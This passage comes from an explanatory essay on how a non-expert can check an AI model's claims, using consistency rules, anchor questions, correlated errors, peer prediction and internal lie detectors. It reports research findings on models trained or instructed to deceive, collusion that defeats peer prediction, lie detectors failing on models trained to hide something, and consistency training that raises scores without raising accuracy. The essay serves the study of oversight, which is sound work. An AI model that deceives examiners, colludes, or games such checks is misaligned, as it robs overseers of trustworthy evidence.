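A forecaster can also obey a rule without knowing anything. One that answers 50% to every question satisfies the rules about opposites and rewordings, and the law of total probability. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) uses the term "vacuous coherence" for a model that almost never contradicts itself because it avoids committing to a statement or its negation. Testing several kinds of rule together makes it harder to pass without knowing anything. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, a forecaster that always answered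 50% would give the four ranges a total of 200%, and its score of 0.25 would be worse than any of the 15 models' scores.

Paleka and colleagues warn that training a model to be consistent could make consistency a poor measure of its accuracy. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The correlations between consistency and accuracy came from models that, as far as anyone knows, developers hadn't trained on these consistency rules. Training that rewards consistency directly may raise a model's consistency score without improving its accuracy, and then a correlation measured on other models no longer applies to it.

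### Searching for truth inside a model

Some researchers have used coherence to find out what a model knows rather than to test what it says. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search. This method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". A simple detector then turns the model's internal activity on each text into a probability that the text is true.

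Nobody tells the detector which answers are right. Training only pushes it to reduce the penalty

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²,

where p is its probability for the "Yes" text and q its probability for the "No" text. The first part is zero when p and q add up to 1. The second part rules out the easy solution of answering 50% to everything, which costs 0.25, while probabilities of 99% and 1% cost only 0.0001.

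Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the detector was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own preferred answers were right 67.2% of the time, and a detector trained with the right answers reached 83.7%. The most interesting result for an examiner came from prompts that began with several wrongly answered questions. These lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. The detector's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so it seemed to have found something that stayed accurate even as the model's answers got worse.

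But the detector can't determine from coherence alone which side is true. Its penalty would be the same if it called every true statement false and every false one true. Burns and colleagues scored it both ways and reported the better result, which requires knowing the answers. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could in principle identify the true side.

The method also assumes that few other patterns in a model's activity obey the same rules as truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this penalty can't single truth out. Sort the questions into two groups in any way at all, for example by whether they have an even number of letters. Let the detector give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for every question in the first group, and the reverse for the second group. The penalty is

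(1 − (1 − 0))² + min(1, 0)² = 0,

which is the best possible score, though the detector has done nothing but count letters.

The proof shows that such detectors exist, but not that training would find them. The researchers therefore tried to get training to produce one. The detectors were supposed to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the detectors' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

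In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the detectors learned her opinion instead of the review's. In another version, Alice gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. The researchers then trained detectors on new texts for which she hadn't given an answer. Almost half of the detectors gave the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies, but did well on other subjects.

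Farquhar and colleagues don't expect adding more rules to solve this. Representing what many different people believe helps a model predict human writing, and a person's beliefs can be coherent and wrong. They admit that their detectors may not have tracked Alice's beliefs at all, because when the prompt stated her opinion, a detector could do as well by checking whether two words matched. They also found that a standard statistical method that ignores consistency made much the same predictions, so the consistency rule probably had little effect on the detectors' predictions.

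### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got much better results with a broader idea of coherence. Their method, internal coherence maximization, has a model label a large set of examples as true or false, and looks for the labels that fit together best. The score for a set of labels is

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

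where α sets the balance between the two parts.

The method measures mutual predictability by hiding each label in turn, showing the model the others, and adding up the log probabilities the model gives to the hidden labels. Labels that follow one idea the model already has, such as mathematical correctness, score well because each is easy to guess from the rest. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same problem, both labelled true.

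The search starts with about eight random labels and then adds or revises one at a time. It keeps any change that raises the score and, to avoid getting stuck, occasionally keeps one that lowers it. The researchers then trained the model on the finished labels. They compared the result with training on labels from a trusted source and with contrast-consistent search.

| Task | Internal coherence maximization | Contrast-consistent search | Trusted labels |
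|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7% | – | 80.5% |

For the third task, the trusted labels were individual annotators' judgements, and the model did better without them. The fourth task is the most relevant to a gap in ability, because people guessed the blogger's gender correctly only about 60% of the time and so couldn't have supplied labels as good as the model's own. The researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with rewards derived from this method. On average, it matched a version trained on professional human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

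So coherence can draw out knowledge that the person asking doesn't have, but only if the model already has the relevant concept. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't favour mentions of the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. It treats this method and debate as ways of making a model's behaviour more coherent, and proves that such self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that produced the data.

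Leaving contradictions out of the score made the results on the misconceptions only moderately worse. But counting them was essential for choosing between replies, because without it the search almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability with most of the success.

Another of their experiments suggests what kind of errors remain. They made a second set of labels with the same share of errors as the method's own, but placed the errors at random. Models trained on these labels did substantially worse than models trained on the method's labels. The researchers suspect that the method's labels fit the model's own understanding better. If so, the remaining errors probably fit it too, which would make them much like self-consistent errors and hard to expose by further questioning.

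### Harder tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that earlier tests used unusually convenient data. They used less convenient examples to test contrast-consistent search and several other methods, including a less compute-intensive stand-in for internal coherence maximization.

In one experiment, the prompt was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but the labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. In another, the methods had to tell malicious computer commands from harmless ones after training on data that was 99% or 100% harmless. No method that learned from this unlabelled data had an AUROC above 0.75. A detector trained on labelled examples of a much easier task scored 0.87 with the larger of two models,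 but only 0.67 with the smaller.

The methods were also overconfident. When the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no agreed answer, the methods gave the opinions scores about as extreme as those for the maths. Combining several detectors, or adding labelled examples of an easy task, only partly helped.

Canavan and colleagues worry most about failures that nobody would notice. They knew the correct answers, so they could tell that a method had sorted statements by politics instead of by truth. Someone using the method on questions that nobody can answer would see only a consistent set of labels.

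### Training a model to be consistent

Dragonevskiy tested the effect of directly rewarding consistency when training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The training penalised the model by the profit that the best possible bettor could make from inconsistencies between a statement and its negation, and between two ways of asking about the same statement. The model also trained on ordinary facts.

In two of the four runs, the model became consistent, but its accuracy on simple chains of reasoning fell to chance. Models could collapse either by giving every statement a probability of 50% or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but no longer depended on whether the statements were true.

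Adding anchor questions largely fixed this. In a second experiment, Dragonevskiy also penalised the model for wrong probabilities on some of the same statements whose truth was known, and 8 of 10 runs avoided a collapse. The probabilities of a statement and its negation typically missed a total of 100% by about 0.3 points, compared with 56 points after training on facts alone. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2%. The anchor questions by themselves reduced the gap for negations to about 24 points, but did not improve consistency between the two ways of asking. The method was less stable in a model with 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs still collapsed.

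Training for accuracy, by contrast, doesn't improve consistency on every rule. The forecasting training in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, which made Qwen3-8B less consistent about opposites, still lowered its average arbitrage score on Paleka and colleagues' ten rules by 15%. (The same paper's main text gives a larger overall improvement, of 44%.)

Dragonevskiy also proves that a model can imitate text perfectly and still be inconsistent. Suppose that half of the writers in the training data assert a claim and half deny it, and that those who assert it write 70% of their texts formally, while those who deny it write 70% of theirs informally. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a 70% chance when asked formally and a 30% chance when asked informally. More data of the same kind won't remove the difference, so a developer who wants the same answer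 to both phrasings has to train for that separately.

This training can make cross-examination less informative. Take model A from the earlier example, with its ten self-consistent errors and 20 inconsistent ones, and suppose that consistency training makes ten of the inconsistent errors consistent without correcting them. The false claims that pass rise from 12 to 21 out of 30, and the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 2.25 to

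0.90 / 0.70 ≈ 1.3.

The model would score higher on a consistency test and its accuracy would stay the same, but passing the test would be weaker evidence that any given claim was true. If the training corrected those ten errors instead, accuracy would rise from 70% to 80%, but the ratio would still fall, to about 1.6. An examiner can't distinguish these two results by checking consistency, but can by measuring accuracy on questions with known answers.

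Developers can at least make the rules harder to satisfy through shortcuts. Paleka and colleagues suggest training against an opponent that looks for the checks the model is most likely to fail. Dragonevskiy tried a simple version, in which a small network learned to choose between genuine bets and decoys that could never guarantee a profit. The share of its stake that the network put on genuine bets rose from about 50% to 75%, and the model trained against it became about as consistent as one trained against the best possible bettor. But even a perfect opponent could not guarantee a profit against the forecaster that gives every range of stock returns a 25% chance.

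## Adding evidence from outside the model's own answers

When a model's answers are consistent but the examiner still can't tell whether they are true, the examiner needs evidence from another source. People face the same problem with human experts. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose sensibly between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the views of other experts, the verdicts of people who assess experts (including those who award degrees), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

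A model's arguments are weak evidence. Goldman thought that a novice who can't follow the substance might still notice that one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none. But he warned that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also give quick, smooth replies. Current models reply smoothly whether they are right or wrong, and non-experts who questioned Claude Opus 4.5 about the answers it was defending did no better than chance.

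A human expert's interests are easier to look up than a model's. Goldman cites a survey of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies funded by drug companies. A model has no funding to declare, but its training can give it a bias, such as a tendency to agree with users instead of correcting them. If developers train their models in similar ways, the models may share that bias, and Goldman considers biases that run through a whole field especially hard for a novice to detect.

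A model's credentials are mostly its scores on standard tests, which are track records that someone else compiled. The remaining outside evidence is the model's track record on the examiner's own questions and the views of other models.

### Anchor questions

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence, because novices can eventually check some of an expert's answers themselves. His example is whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 only an astronomer could answer this, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such questions right probably knows something that the novice doesn't, especially if each question has too many possible answers for a lucky guess to be likely.

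An examiner can test a model on questions with known answers much more thoroughly than they could test a person. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI may be both an expert and a scientific instrument. A doctor won't answer hundreds of test questions before each consultation, but anyone can put them to a model to calibrate it, as they would a thermometer. The examiner mixes these anchor questions in with the real ones, in similar wording and random order, so that the model can't easily tell which answers someone will check.

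Suppose that the model gets 50 anchor questions right out of 50. Its error rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 50 right answers in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰, and this falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%.

If there are no mistakes on 50 anchors, the examiner can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 6%. One mistake in 50 would raise this limit to about 9%. Lowering it to 1% would take 299 anchors without a mistake.

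These limits apply only to questions of the same kind as the anchors, and error rates can differ greatly between easy and hard questions on the same subject. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested models on contract questions without showing them a relevant definition, and sorted the 6,529 questions by estimated difficulty. The error rate was 1.0% in the easiest group and 52.3% in the hardest. An examiner who drew all 50 anchors from the easiest group would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no mistakes.

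It is hard to match the anchors to the real question in difficulty. The contract study ranked its questions by how little probability a small model gave to the right answer. An examiner can rank the anchors this way but not the real question, because the ranking requires knowing the right answer. It doesn't help much to ask the examinee how hard the question is, either. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that models taking a graduate economics exam could pick out the very hardest tasks, but otherwise their difficulty ratings barely tracked their success.

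The available anchor questions may also be too easy for a very strong model. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) builds anchor sets from questions that at least one model in a panel of existing models answers correctly between 20% and 80% of the time. If a new model is much better than the whole panel, few of these questions will be near the limit of its ability, so the estimate of that ability will be imprecise.

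A partial remedy is to ask questions that someone can check later, even if they are too hard for anyone to answer at the time. But the answers must not be in the training data. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro after the outcomes had become public. All three models were right with extreme confidence on 27% of the questions, which Spiro flagged as probable leaks. Without those questions, Claude's Brier score worsened from 0.161 to 0.212. Part of that change would occur even without leaks, because removing questions that a forecaster answered confidently and correctly worsens its average score. Questions about events that haven't happened yet avoid the leakage problem, but the examiner has to wait for the outcomes.

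For the Swedish road, an examiner could ask a historian to write questions about other old roads, using documents that have never been online. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, would doubt that this helps a novice much, because he argues that applying Goldman's criteria to a persistent dispute requires the expertise the novice lacks. If a mechanic replaces your brake pads and the new ones work, you know the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a model that gives the right dates for 50 well-documented roads may be poor at judging which of several poorly documented roads came first. The historian may be able to tell how similar the two tasks are, but an examiner who isn't a historian has to rely on the historian's judgment.

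### Testing the examiner with anchors

Anchors can also measure how good the examination is. *SALUS* (2026) gives a real example, though its checker is a group of models that audits test sets and doesn't question anyone. Each item in these sets pairs a question in English with a database query that should answer it, and many of the queries are wrong. The researchers labelled 200 items by hand. Their checker flagged 91% of the wrong items and 11% of the right ones. If e is the true share of wrong items in the full set, the checker should flag a share of

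0.91e + 0.11(1 − e).

Setting this equal to the share it did flag and solving for e gives an estimate of 39% (95% confidence interval: 33% to 45%).

The same two rates give the likelihood ratio of a pass:

L = (1 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.91) ≈ 10.

If 61% of the items are initially right, a pass raises the chance that an item is right to about 94%. The ratio behind this estimate is uncertain, because the published figures imply that 68 of the 200 items were wrong and that the checker missed only six of them. The true ratio could easily be 5 or 20.

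If a strong model makes no mistakes on 50 anchors, the examiner has an upper limit on its error rate but no false claims on which to test the examination. The examiner could tell a copy of the model to defend wrong answers, but an examination that catches these lies may not catch honest mistakes.

### Other models as witnesses

Asking a second model is easy and requires no knowledge of the subject. But the second model may be like a witness who copies another's testimony. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence to his word. A second expert's agreement is evidence only if it is more likely when the first expert is right than when the first is wrong.

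In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) replies that the independence principle behind Goldman's argument isn't true in general, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. A follower who chose a guru after comparing several would add some evidence, but the examiner would still need to know how well the follower chose.

An examiner can measure how much models depend on one another by counting the mistakes they share. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another set of questions, usually with ten options, pairs of wrong answers from 349 models matched 42% of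 the time, compared with 13% by chance. Errors matched more often between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and also between more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

The effect on an examination depends on both whether the models fail on the same questions and whether they pick the same wrong answer. Suppose both models are right 80% of the time on questions with four options. The last row of this table assumes that the second model fails on half of the questions the first gets wrong, instead of the usual fifth.

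| How the models' errors are related | Second agrees when first is right | Second agrees when first is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Chance of truth after agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, with wrong answers spread evenly | 80% | 6.7% | 12 | 98% |
| Same wrong answer in 60% of joint failures | 80% | 12% | 6.7 | 96% |
| The same, and they tend to fail on the same questions | 87.5% | 30% | 2.9 | 92% |

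In the worst of these cases, agreement still raises the chance that an answer is true from 80% to 92%. But an agreed answer is four times as likely to be wrong as it would be if the errors were unrelated.

There is some evidence that this problem grows as models improve. Two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so raw agreement is misleading. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore used a measure of the form

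κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If those two models matched on 91% of questions, for example, κ would be 0.5. The researchers' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made mistakes that were more alike.

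Models also tend to mark similar models generously. When Qwen2.5-72B marked written answers, it passed 71% of those from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored ten points higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrate models more accurate than themselves. They overrate less accurate models because they accept the mistakes they share with them. A weak judge may therefore reject a strong model's best answers while accepting errors they share.

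These studies used models that are now old, but newer work suggests the same thing. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, note that models from different providers don't necessarily fail independently. They propose a way to choose witnesses without knowing any right answers, which is to compress two models' replies to ordinary prompts with a program like those that make zip files. If the replies take up much less space compressed together than separately, they share patterns. The researchers corrected for length and character frequency, then compared 38 models on ten sets of test questions. On all ten sets, pairs with less in common tended to share fewer wrong answers, though the relationship was modest (average correlation −0.22). When groups of five models chosen this way answered by majority vote, they gave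 about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of equal ability.

Separate copies of one model are much worse witnesses. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters. For ten copies it gives

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4.

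Ten copies trading in a simulated market were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy working alone.

Spiro found an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of models from three different companies, and concluded that they are effectively one source with some noise. That conclusion is probably too strong, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question would then have perfectly correlated errors, even though they share no misconception and merely failed to foresee the same events. Still, Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, so the models may well be unusually alike. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more generally that how alike models look depends on what one counts as independence and on which models and questions one includes.

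### Peer prediction

Counting votes rewards a model for agreeing with the majority. Peer prediction rewards it for giving an answer that helps someone predict what the others will answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted this idea from economics. Several strong models answer the same question. A weaker model, which the researchers call the expert but whose job is to predict, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The helper earns

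log P(target's answer | helper's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If the helper's answer raises the probability from 10% to 40%, the helper earns log 4, or about 1.4. If the answer lowers the probability to 5%, the helper loses about 0.7. Every participant takes a turn in each role, and the method adds up the scores without anyone needing to know the right answer.

The researchers' intuition is that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who gets it wrong can't predict the right solution. The best helper is therefore the best-informed participant, even if it is in the minority.

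Their first theorem assumes that all the models start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. If they all try to maximise their scores, honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no model expects to gain by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium pays any of them more. A second theorem allows the models to start with different beliefs, as long as these come from one population and don't differ without limit. Honesty is then nearly an equilibrium if the numbers of participants and predictors are both at least

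(16K / ε) × log(K / ε + |A| / δ).

Here K limits how much the models' beliefs differ and how much one answer can reveal about another, ε is the most anyone can expect to gain by lying, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance the guarantee fails. With K = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, this comes to about 720 participants and 720 predictors. The experiments used far fewer, so the theorem doesn't explain their results. Smaller groups may still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

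Qiu and colleagues used models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters and about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects. In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second round of training recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Rewards from a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

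In another experiment, the researchers instructed copies of one model to answer either honestly or deceptively, then checked how well each method told them apart. Small models that only judged the answers did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold, and it worked better as the difference grew.

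The opposite happens in an ordinary examination. Qiu and colleagues explain it by comparing the predictor to a juror. A juror who already understands the case hardly needs a witness and will expect much the same thing whether the witness is honest or lying, while a juror who doesn't understand the case depends on the witness. These invented figures show the effect on the score.

| Predictor | Probability of target's answer, unaided | After an honest answer | After a deceptive answer | Gap between the two scores |
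|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 90% | 75% | 0.18 |
| Weak | 20% | 60% | 10% | 1.79 |

The weak predictor has to understand the answers well enough to use them, because if it ignored them, every score would be zero.

The results also don't fit this explanation consistently. A predictor with half a billion parameters gave the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the higher score on 80% of questions, but one with 3 billion parameters did so on only 44%. In a separate test of whether scores tracked correct answers, the correlation was 0.19 with the half-billion-parameter predictor and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary 7-billion-parameter judge. Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low even for good methods. The researchers recommend testing several predictors on questions with known answers, so peer prediction needs these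 anchors too.

Peer prediction also works better in some subjects than in others. Across topics within a subject, the correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For questions about the history of a Swedish road, peer prediction might be uninformative or even misleading.

Peer prediction can rank models, but it doesn't give the probability that a claim is true. Most of the deception in the experiments came from models instructed to deceive, although the pattern also held for one model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. Qiu and colleagues used model size to measure the gap in ability, but size is only a rough guide to ability. They didn't test current frontier models, which might deceive more skilfully.

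Collusion is a more basic problem, because the theorems cover only one participant lying alone. When at least two of four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter predictor gave the deceptive ones higher scores. A much smaller predictor did better, but its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

Shared misconceptions can have the same effect without any lying, since a model is honest under the theorems even if it sincerely gives the wrong date for a road. If three of four models have learned the same wrong date, each one's answer makes the other two easy to predict. In theory the fourth model could still score well, because a predictor that knew the common mistake could infer it from the right answer. But a weak predictor is unlikely to know which mistakes are common. Since strong models share mistakes, peer prediction is better evidence that a model isn't lying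 than that it is right.

### Detectors that read internal activity

An examiner with access to the model's internals can avoid relying on its words. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained simple lie detectors on models' internal activity and used them during later training to send suspicious replies to a more reliable reviewer. With detectors set to catch 99% of deceptive replies, the rate of undetected deception after training fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion, so in this experiment oversight worked better on the larger model. But the detectors transferred badly to unfamiliar kinds of data. At a setting that caught 90% of lies, a detector wrongly flagged 1.9% of a Qwen model's honest replies if it had trained on the same kind of data, and up to 67%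 if it hadn't. An honest reply was therefore about 10 times as likely as a lie to go unflagged in the first case, but only about 3 times as likely in the worst case. The lies in this test also contradicted something in the conversation, which a lie about an obscure subject needn't do, and similar detectors performed close to chance on the 13 models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide something. Lie detectors aren't designed to catch honest mistakes, but *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that adding a second model's internal activity helped to detect these, even when the second model was smaller than the first. A 3-billion-parameter model raised the AUROC for detecting a 7-billion-parameter model's self-consistent errors from 0.83 to 0.85, so a weaker examiner's own model may help.

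### Combining the evidence and reporting it

Multiplying the likelihood ratios from different tests overstates the evidence when the same false claims tend to pass both. Suppose that 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones pass a cross-examination, a ratio of 1.8, and that a second model's agreement has a ratio of 2.9, as in the last row of the earlier table. Multiplying gives about 5.3. But the false claims that survive questioning are likely to be ones that other models also get wrong. If the second model agrees with half of those, instead of the 30% of false claims it agrees with overall, the ratio for its agreement falls to 0.875 / 0.5 = 1.75, and the combined ratio is about 3.2. An examiner can avoid guessing at this overlap by running the whole procedure on anchors and counting how many false claims pass every test.

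A reader who wasn't at the examination needs those counts to judge how much a pass shows. A short report on an examination about old roads might contain the following, with invented figures.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Rules used | Rewordings must get the same date; each stage of a route must start where the last one ended |
| Examiner's ability | Not a historian; answered 18 of 200 anchors correctly without help |
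| Anchor results | 200 questions about other roads from unpublished documents; the model got 24 wrong |
| Other models | Two, from different developers; both repeated 10 of the 24 wrong answers |
| Claims that passed | 158 of 176 true ones and 14 of 24 false ones |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | About 1.5, plausibly between 1.2 and 2.3 |

In this example, a pass raises the chance that a claim is true from 88% to 92%, if the question at issue resembles the anchors. The report should state who judged that it does, and why.

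The examiner's own score shows how many of the anchors the examiner could have judged without questioning the model. Those anchors are best left out of the ratio.

When the evidence comes from other models, the number of mistakes they share is more useful to report than a list of their developers. Goel and colleagues call for researchers to report how similar models are, and Kim and colleagues advise calibrating every pairing of model and judge against known answers. Following Jo, the report should also state how much overlap would be expected by chance, and on which questions. Ten shared mistakes out of 24 would be alarming for dates, which have hundreds of possible wrong answers, but unremarkable for yes-or-no questions.

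If the model got every anchor right, the report should give the upper limit on its error rate and state that the examiner couldn't estimate the likelihood ratio of a pass.
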